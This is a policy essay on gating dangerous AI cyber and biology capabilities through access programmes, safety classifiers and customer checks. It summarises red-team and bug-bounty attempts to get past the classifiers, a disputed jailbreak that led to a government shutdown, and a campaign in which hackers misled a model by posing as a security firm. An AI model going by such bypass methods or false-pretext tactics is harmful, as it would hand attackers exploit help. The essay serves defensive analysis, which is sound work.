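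Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases in which attackers stole or misused business customers' credentials. Customer-held records should work well against such attacks, because the customer also wants to catch the attacker. They seem weaker when the customer itself is malicious, or when the insider misusing the system is also the person who investigates misuse. Anthropic keeps its real-time filters running either way, but it gives up some of its ability to investigate suspicious patterns itself.

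Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove participants for serving clients without permission. An organisation using Anthropic's developer console that exceeds its cap on users automatically loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. On its Daybreak help page, OpenAI explains how administrators turn access on but describes no procedure for withdrawing it.

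Withdrawing access only stops further use. A malicious user who has already received a list of security flaws still has it after the account is closed, so it matters a great deal how quickly the provider notices the misuse.

### A few institutions or many verified people

Differential access means controlling who gets a capability so that it helps defenders more than attackers. A developer can promote access to a low-risk capability by opening it to everybody and helping defenders adopt it. For a riskier capability, it can manage access by vetting defenders and monitoring how they use it. For the most dangerous capabilities, it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a smaller, select group.

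Anthropic and OpenAI each use all of these policies at once. Both companies promote access. Anyone can use Fable 5.2 to review code or patch known flaws, and Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders when it launched Trusted Access. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are managed access, as are Red Team Access and Daybreak Red, which have tighter checks. Specialized Access and GPT-6 Cyber come closest to denial by default, which was also the policy for Mythos Preview in April.

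Limiting access to a few institutions makes most sense when a capability is new and nobody yet knows how attackers would use it. The provider can examine each partner closely and has fewer accounts to watch. If the partners make widely used software, their fixes also protect many other people. But a few institutions can still mean many users, since a single bank might give access to hundreds of employees. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users partly address this.

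The main weakness is that many of the people who need help are not on the list. As OpenAI points out, not every organisation has a security team on duty when somebody discloses a flaw on a Friday night. Volunteers maintain some of the software that large companies rely on, and they are unlikely to be among a provider's first 50 partners. Through Glasswing, Anthropic tried to reach them indirectly by donating $4 million to open-source security organisations and helping to scan widely used projects. This has some value, but maintainers who can't use the model directly still have to wait for somebody else to choose their project.

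Opening access to anyone who passes a check reaches far more of these defenders. It also makes the provider's choices somewhat less arbitrary, because applicants can read the requirements and try again if they fail. But even a very good check lets more malicious users through when more people take it. If one approved user in a thousand were malicious, a programme with 50 users would probably have none, while one with 10,000 would have about ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those ten could do, which is a good reason to offer individuals only the lower tiers.

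Anthropic has also tried to avoid the choice by sharing the model's results without giving people direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security, which runs Mythos on their code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. Security companies can build similar tools. Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Users cannot ask for an exploit through a tool that only returns patches.

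This seems a good way to help defenders who have no security experts, and it is probably the safest way to distribute patches. It protects less well against misuse of the list of flaws, which is what an attacker would want. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but anyone can get a copy of a free software library.

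## How well do filters hold back everyone else?

Fable and Mythos have the same model weights, so anyone using Fable is using a model that can write working exploits. It is mainly safety classifiers that stop the public from getting those exploits. Anthropic and outside testers have spent a good deal of time trying to get past these classifiers, and in June 2026 a dispute over one bypass took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

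### What the classifiers read

Anthropic screens for harmful cybersecurity use in two stages. First, a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Anything suspicious goes to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

To train its classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the bypasses it worried about most. It then added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model does by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

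Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A disguised request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through. An attacker who finds a small weakness may also gain only answers to requests within the margin, which were harmless anyway. The drawback is that most requests in the margin come from honest people.

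When the classifiers block a request in Claude's apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch that model was Opus 4.8. When they block a request made through the API, the request fails and the developer receives a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

A blocked attacker can therefore still get help from Opus 4.8, and the classifiers withhold only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference was large for exploit writing in the Firefox test, where Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote a full exploit in 88.4 percent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. When nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but on average they did so after 27 turns, so the model may have done some preparatory work first.

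### Attempts to get past them

Anthropic gave testers tasks such as exploiting a known flaw or building ransomware. It picked tasks that older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. A universal bypass would be the most worrying outcome, because an attacker could reuse it across tasks. The table gives the main external test results that Anthropic published with Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September.

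| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two bypasses, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty, June | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute, June | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |
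| Trajectory Labs, June | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier bypass, about five more on a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal bypass |
| 10a Labs, June | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal bypass |
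| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, September | Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

At the June launch, Anthropic announced that its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the hours are estimated from the number of attempts, and nearly all the attempts were in the public contest, where the target was Opus 4.8. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which a real attacker might well be able to do.

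The UK AI Security Institute got further in a few days. When Fable 5 launched, the institute's testers could not yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, but they were still working on it. The institute cautioned that its times do not show how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Its result still probably deserves more weight than the bounty's, because its experts attacked the final safeguards on the real model.

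Another partner tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful request. So the classifiers seem to stop people who copy a technique from the internet, while a skilled team that develops its own can make some progress within hours. The classifiers are probably enough to stop a curious amateur, but they may only add to a well-funded criminal group's costs, which is roughly what Anthropic said it was aiming for.

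The best evidence on how the effort needed to bypass filters has changed comes from an automated attacker that Anthropic runs against its own models. The attacker gets up to 400 turns per task and can start over after a block. It completed 73 percent of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57 percent against Opus 4.8 and 5 percent against Fable 5. In September, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 on a revised set of tasks. Bypasses therefore seem to have become much harder with Fable 5 and to have stayed about as hard since, even though the newer classifiers block fewer harmless requests. Many of the tasks were simple, so the results are a poor guide to how a long and complicated attack would fare.

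Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four of its September sessions, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what an attacker could already do. But a classifier can screen only the part of a project that goes through its own provider, and an attacker can use several providers.

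These tests also can't measure how much misuse gets through in ordinary use. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), who work on safeguards at Anthropic, provide some evidence on this in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each response, their system asks Claude whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

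Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful. At those rates, the system would flag 780 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. That is far too inaccurate for blocking people automatically, but it would leave reviewers with about 11,000 conversations to search instead of a million. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The method covers every kind of harm that Anthropic prohibits, so this misuse may not have involved hacking or biology. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a lack of successful bypasses in testing as proof that little misuse is getting through.

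### Amazon's report and the June shutdown

Within days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June, a user known as Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its strongest safeguards. Getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse is easier than bypassing a separate classifier, which can still block the answer.

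Amazon's findings had far greater consequences. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a large cloud provider, and it is unclear whether it ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

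On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and many of Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

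The government's supporters describe this as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said it was "overly confident". An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a small hole in the safeguards was alarming because nobody could be sure what else might get through.

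Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Its later tests support this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one exploit demonstration produced it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, the bypass let Amazon do routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

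Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and largely agreed. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with their findings. This is useful outside support, although Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish".

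Anthropic seems to have the better argument about the bypass. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, attackers gained almost nothing by getting it from Fable 5. The government's broader worry was more reasonable, because one finding can't show how far a more determined team would get. The UK institute's partial success, which Anthropic had published at launch, was a stronger reason for concern than Amazon's report. But export controls were a strange remedy for either concern. A bypass works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order also took the model away from defenders.

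The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases.

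The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, programmers may have put up with more interruptions for fairly little extra safety. By September, Anthropic was letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which is probably close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

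### A scale for rating bypasses

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to decide how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
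- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow bypass had revealed an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software.

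Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers something new and dangerous. The same bypass would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the model's help would be worth nothing to an attacker.

Amazon's bypass would presumably rate at or near 0 if Anthropic's comparisons are right. The scale might have helped in June, but only if both sides had accepted those comparisons, which can't be run within a 90-minute deadline. A developer that picks the comparison models also has an interest in showing that its bypassed model did nothing special, so an independent body could run the comparisons instead.

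A harder problem is that the scale rates what people have already obtained through a bypass, while the officials were worried about what somebody might obtain next. The breadth score captures some of this future risk if testers try enough tasks. The discoverability score can also change overnight, because a technique that took months of specialist work scores 0 while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the full score once somebody posts it online.

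In September Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical bypass on this scale is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a very capable model. The claim doesn't rule out universal bypasses that are hard to find, which a well-resourced attacker would look for.

### The cost to legitimate users

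Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions is an average, and the share would be much higher for a security engineer or a biologist. Blocked users usually get a somewhat worse answer, since Opus 4.8 is a capable model, but sometimes a block ruins the whole task. Anthropic ran two benchmarks of ordinary computer use and business workflows with Fable 5's safeguards on, and reported that the model scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

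The filters affected biology most at launch. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5, knowing that most of the people asking them had no harmful purpose. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the range of questions that triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic argues that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a fair argument, especially since the harm from a single biological disaster could outweigh the annoyance of a great many users. But biologists and medical users bore most of the burden of an early release that mainly benefited other people.

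Anthropic also planned one restriction that users would not have noticed. To avoid speeding up rival AI developers, it intended Fable 5 to give less effective help with building frontier AI models, without telling the user or switching to another model. Willison (2026), who believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions, quoted its estimate that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the plan with an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Even when hidden restrictions affect few people, they have a drawback that visible ones don't, because users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of rephrasing the question or using another tool.

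The filters have since become much less intrusive. The August update cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. For that update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules for what to block and what to allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier.

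In cybersecurity, Anthropic said that people using Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from better classifiers, and the rest came from letting everyone search source code for flaws, because Anthropic had changed its mind about how dangerous that was. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a stronger model.

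Professional biologists have gained the least from these changes. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for their research or for drug development, and Fable 5.1 still sent such work to an Opus model. To use the stronger model, they have to go through an access programme and convince Anthropic that they are who they say they are.

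## Can customer checks pick out malicious users?

A provider can try to check an applicant's identity, their affiliation with an organisation or profession, and their intent, meaning what they plan to do with the capability. Intent matters most to the provider and is the hardest to check.

### What each kind of check can establish

A government photo ID and a live selfie are fairly good evidence that an applicant is the person named on the document, but weak evidence of what that person wants. A check helps identify malicious applicants only to the extent that they fail it more often than honest ones do. Someone using a stolen name may well fail, but plenty of criminals have valid passports, and one the police have never caught looks the same as an honest applicant.

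Identity checks are still useful. Besides providing the deterrence and the trail for investigators that Wybitul values, they make bans last longer, because a banned user needs someone else's documents to return rather than just a new email address. All of this works much less well against people the police can't reach, such as hackers employed by a foreign intelligence service, who have little to fear from being named.

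Affiliation is better evidence of intent. Most people who work in a vaccine laboratory have a good reason to ask about viruses, and a provider can confirm with the laboratory that an applicant works there. Professional certificates can also show that somebody knows how to handle dangerous material responsibly. But affiliation checks favour people with well-known employers. A self-taught bug hunter may be just as honest as a bank's security engineer but have nobody to vouch for them.

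No document shows what a person intends, and malicious applicants can lie when a provider asks what they plan to do. Asking is still useful because the provider can later compare applicants' answers with how they use their accounts. OpenAI requires Daybreak applicants to be willing to answer further questions both before and after they get access. If someone who applied to analyse malware spends a week probing a hospital's network, OpenAI has good reason to ask why.

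### An illustrative calculation

Suppose 100,000 people apply to an access programme and 100 of them are malicious. These numbers are invented because no provider has published real ones. Suppose also that the check catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the rest. It then admits 10 malicious applicants and turns away 1,998 honest ones.

The check reduces the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,800 of those admitted. But only 90 of the 2,088 people it rejects, or about 4 percent, are attackers. A provider therefore shouldn't treat a failed check as proof of bad intentions, and it needs a decent way for people to appeal.

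Whether 10 attackers are tolerable depends on how much harm each can do before the provider notices. If each caused $1 million of damage through hacking, the total would be $10 million, or about $100 for every honest user admitted. Access to a strong model could easily be worth more than that to a defender. The risk is even easier to justify if the attackers could have got similar help elsewhere.

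If a single attacker could use the capability to start a pandemic, 10 malicious users are far too many. Even a check that caught 99 percent of malicious applicants would let one through. For a capability like that, the provider would have to admit far fewer people or rely on controls that still work when an approved user turns out to be malicious.

The calculation also overstates how well the check works. The 10 attackers who get through would probably be the best prepared, and so the most dangerous. And the calculation assumes that everybody applies only once. If rejected attackers can try again under new names, with the same 10 percent chance each time, more than half of them will get through within seven attempts.

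### Company agents and banks

Researchers have tested customer checks in finance by posing as bad customers. A shell company is little more than a legal identity. Most are legitimate, but one that can't be traced to its owner is very useful for laundering money or paying bribes. International rules require that the authorities be able to find the owner, but in practice this depends on whether the agents who set up companies ask their customers for identification.

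For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these agents in 182 countries. They assigned versions of the email at random. Some seemed innocuous, some claimed to be from people doing government procurement work in a highly corrupt country, and some suggested a link to terrorism.

In 48 percent of replies, the agents did not ask for a certified copy of photo identification, which was the researchers' standard for following the rules, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identification. Outside the United States, where the researchers ran a separate experiment, customers had to approach about 12 agents on average to be offered an untraceable company. Customers with the corruption profile needed 11.3 approaches and innocuous ones 11.5, so the agents barely distinguished between them. The agents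 screened customers with the terrorism profile better, but those customers still needed only 18.5 approaches, which is feasible for anyone with an email account.

The results varied a lot by country. Getting an untraceable company took an average of 25.2 approaches to agents in tax havens, but only 7.8 in rich, developed countries. In the separate American experiment, only 10 of 1,722 agents asked for certified identification. Several countries that regulate these agents had near-perfect records, so such checks can work where they are enforced. But a criminal can keep looking for a lax agent. AI has the same problem if one company checks its customers carefully while a rival offers a similar model to anyone.

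When the customer offered extra money to avoid the rules, the share of agents outside the United States who asked for proper identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. Telling agents about the rules made no clear difference, but mentioning the US tax authority made American agents less likely to offer an anonymous company. AI providers also earn money from the customers they approve, which is a reason to have someone outside the company test their checks.

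The same researchers later set up real shell companies and asked banks for accounts. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2021) describes an early version of the study with 12 companies and 5,000 banks. Banks replied less often to the companies with a terrorism risk and refused them more often. But the rules call for a closer look at risky customers, and banks tended simply to accept or reject their requests instead.

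The final version of *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) concluded that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money on offer made little difference either. The paper suggests that banks may just follow routines. AI access programmes seem in real danger of doing the same as they grow, because a reviewer with hundreds of applications a day may end up checking only whether the form is complete. Both experiments relied on email, though, and some agents and banks might have asked for more before completing a sale or opening an account.

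Estimates of how much criminal money the authorities recover are even less encouraging. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent. Statewatch's *Crime pays well says Europol report* (2016) gives an estimate from the European police agency Europol that authorities in the European Union froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the researcher Ronald Pol, who put the amount recovered at about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, or 0.1 percent, and compliance costs at more than $300 billion.

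These figures are a poor measure of customer checks, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is and a system that deterred most criminals would leave little to seize. But there isn't much evidence of deterrence either. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a review by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, puts illicit finance at roughly 2 to 5 percent of the world economy and finds that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed it. The Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Conference Proceedings* (2020) report that no paper or discussion at a research conference on the subject produced persuasive evidence that the rules, as countries now apply them, reduce the underlying crimes.

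The records seem to help police investigate crimes that have already happened. Judge and Kashyap describe a US government survey of staff at six law enforcement agencies, in which 72 percent had used banks' reports in existing investigations. The US tax authority's criminal investigators said that a bank or other business had filed a report related to the main suspect in more than 83 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. This doesn't show that the reports led to the prosecutions, since the investigators might have caught many of these people anyway. Still, the evidence fits the view that identity checks are better at producing records for investigators than at keeping criminals out.

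Customer checks can also produce a very large number of reports. US financial institutions filed just over 60,000 reports of suspicious activity in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the growth reflects better detection and how much comes from institutions reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves. An AI provider that faced penalties for missing an attacker, but none for reporting an innocent user, would also have an incentive to report anything doubtful.

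### DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem much closer to the one in AI biology. Their products are essential for medical research, but someone could also use them to build a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome, and the DNA company sent it to a house in London.

*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt 2024), testimony to the US Senate, describes a later, larger test. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The buyer had no connection with influenza research, gave a false name, and falsely claimed to work for an organization that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped DNA, enough in total to make the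 virus three times over.

The suppliers broke no law, because US rules restricted the virus but not pieces of its DNA. The test is strong evidence that a false name and an implausible employer didn't stop these orders. It is much weaker evidence about whether a serious affiliation check would stop them, since a supplier that looked up the organisation could have asked why it needed influenza DNA.

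US government guidance from 2023 separates the two kinds of check, advising nucleic acid suppliers to verify every customer's identity and, for orders containing worrying sequences, to verify that the customer has a legitimate use for them (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Warning signs include a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job, or an unusual payment or delivery method.

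The guidance is voluntary. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed similar rules, but an executive order overrode it in 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening. The proposal was still under consideration when Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026.

Customer checks are difficult partly because paying an expert to investigate a doubtful order takes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper. Suppliers and others have asked the government to help with lists of approved and banned customers. Esvelt says suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to the wrong people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. AI companies also have to judge which virologists and projects are legitimate, and they probably know less about virology than DNA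 suppliers do.

There are still good reasons to check customers, because a check that misses some malicious users can be worthwhile when it costs little and the harm it might prevent is enormous. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening DNA orders, though any such figure depends heavily on how likely one thinks an attack is.

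### A vetted hacking tool

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an attacker inside a client's network. Its maker, Fortra, vets customers before selling it. Criminals still made it one of their standard tools, mostly by using pirated copies of older versions. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a group representing healthcare organisations obtained a US court order against the servers running these copies. Microsoft had linked ransomware groups that used the pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

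In June 2024 police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, identified 690 internet addresses associated with criminal use of the program. Internet companies had taken down 593 of them by the end of that week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

That is a success, but it came after years of abuse and required the courts, the police and a very large technology company. It also doesn't show that ransomware fell by close to 80 percent, because criminals can switch to rival tools. The vetting may have worked quite well for direct sales, but it couldn't stop people from using copies that had already left the company's control. A hosted AI model is much easier to control than Cobalt Strike, because the provider can close an account and leave the user with no program to run. An open-weight model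 is harder to control than Cobalt Strike, because people can get it without pirating it.

### False names and false firms on AI services

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for identification in their access programmes for security work, but most ordinary accounts on AI services don't require a passport. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an intermediate check for organisations that wanted certain advanced models through its API. It required government identification from one person and let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes opening a thousand accounts much harder than opening one.

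In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers posed as employees of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said the group got into a small number of its targets. It detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days, and notified the victims.

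The attackers made their claim in the conversation, where Claude had no way to verify it, so this case does not prove that customer checks fail. An access programme that required a company registration, certified staff and evidence of past work would have taken them considerably more effort to get into. A state could probably meet those requirements by setting up a front company or recruiting someone at a real one. But a convincing front company takes months to prepare and leaves records, and losing it after ten days would set the attackers back more than losing a few accounts.

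The case also shows how much the provider depends on monitoring what users do. Penetration testers do attack their clients, so the story was fairly plausible for the early requests, but much less so for break-ins at some 30 unrelated organisations in different industries. Anthropic could not have detected that pattern at sign-up, even with a very thorough check.

Other groups have relied on large numbers of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were collecting the answers to train their own models, which violated its terms and its ban on use from China. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

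These companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than hack a hospital or make a virus, but their accounts show how hard it is to screen users when new identities are easy to get. Exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, so no single account had to stand out, and each ban did little to disrupt the network. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it said fraudsters had exploited most often. Security research is also the kind of affiliation that a provider would like to reward with more access.

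Identity checks should help more against these networks than against the hackers who posed as a security firm. Getting 24,000 people's documents past a selfie check is possible in principle but expensive, and reused documents or faces would let the provider link the accounts. An attacker who needs only one good account faces a fixed and fairly small cost from the same check.

### Customers who rent computers

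Someone who can't get a capability from an AI company might rent computers from a cloud provider and run or train a model there. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity requirement came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. By the end of that year the department had still not issued a final rule.

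*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes going much further, with checks on everyone who buys large amounts of computing power and ways to verify where the chips are after the sale. The aim is to make it possible to halt the training of dangerously powerful models anywhere in the world.

Such checks make more sense for training a frontier model than for using one. Training takes a huge number of chips, so there are few customers to examine and the provider can see how much they rent. Running an open-weight model takes far fewer, and a small customer running one looks much like thousands of others. Even a perfect identity check would give the cloud company little idea of what the model was doing. A rule limited to foreigners would also miss domestic criminals, and it would depend on knowing who is foreign, which Anthropic couldn't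 reliably establish for its own users in June 2026.

### Privacy

The main objection to customer checks is that they link a person's real name to what they ask. A company's questions about its own software could reveal where it is weak, and a biologist's could reveal unpublished research. Hackers might steal these records, or a government might demand them. In response, Wybitul recommends that providers have clear privacy policies and use tools such as Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Wybitul also suggests that providers manually approve researchers whose countries don't offer the right certificate in the meantime.

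These measures are sensible, but privacy conflicts with keeping an audit trail. An identity check loses much of its purpose if investigators can never connect a conversation to a name. As a compromise, a separate company could hold the identity documents and connect them to an account only when there is good evidence of abuse. That would protect users from curious employees and many leaks, though probably not from a court order.

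The history of banking gives some support to the fear that the checks will spread. Judge and Kashyap describe US money-laundering law as "a largely one-way ratchet". Congress passed the first version in 1970 to help enforce criminal and tax laws, then expanded it for the war on drugs and again after the attacks of September 2001. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the original law on privacy grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Banks still have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and because that threshold has never risen with inflation, it covers many more transactions than it did at first. Confidential data has also leaked. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 documents from the Treasury's financial crimes unit, most of them reports on suspicious customers.

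Judge and Kashyap argue that effective enforcement, civil liberties and wide access to banking eventually conflict, but that the present system could improve a good deal before they do. The same is probably true of AI. A provider can ask for identification only from people who want restricted capabilities, so someone who wants help with an essay doesn't have to show a passport.

This is a good reply as long as few people need the restricted tiers, but it is less reassuring to a professional biologist, who must either hand over personal documents or use a weaker model.

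It is also hard to decide how long to keep the records. Anthropic's usual limit of 30 days reduces what a leak could expose. US guidance asks DNA suppliers to keep records of worrying orders for at least three years, and an industry group requires its members to keep their screening results for eight. Keeping records for years is worse for privacy, but someone preparing a biological attack might well take more than a month, and a 30-day record could be gone by the time anyone knew to look.

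## How does access escape from trusted hands?

Even if a provider approved only honest people, the capability could still reach others. A criminal could take over an approved user's account. A supplier could fail to secure its own access to the model. An employee of an approved firm, or of the provider, could sell access or results. Someone could copy the model weights. The model itself could also do harm while an approved user was running it, even if no outsider had gained access.

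Some of these breaches are much easier to undo than others. The provider can close a stolen account or cut off a careless supplier, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

### Mythos Preview's first two weeks

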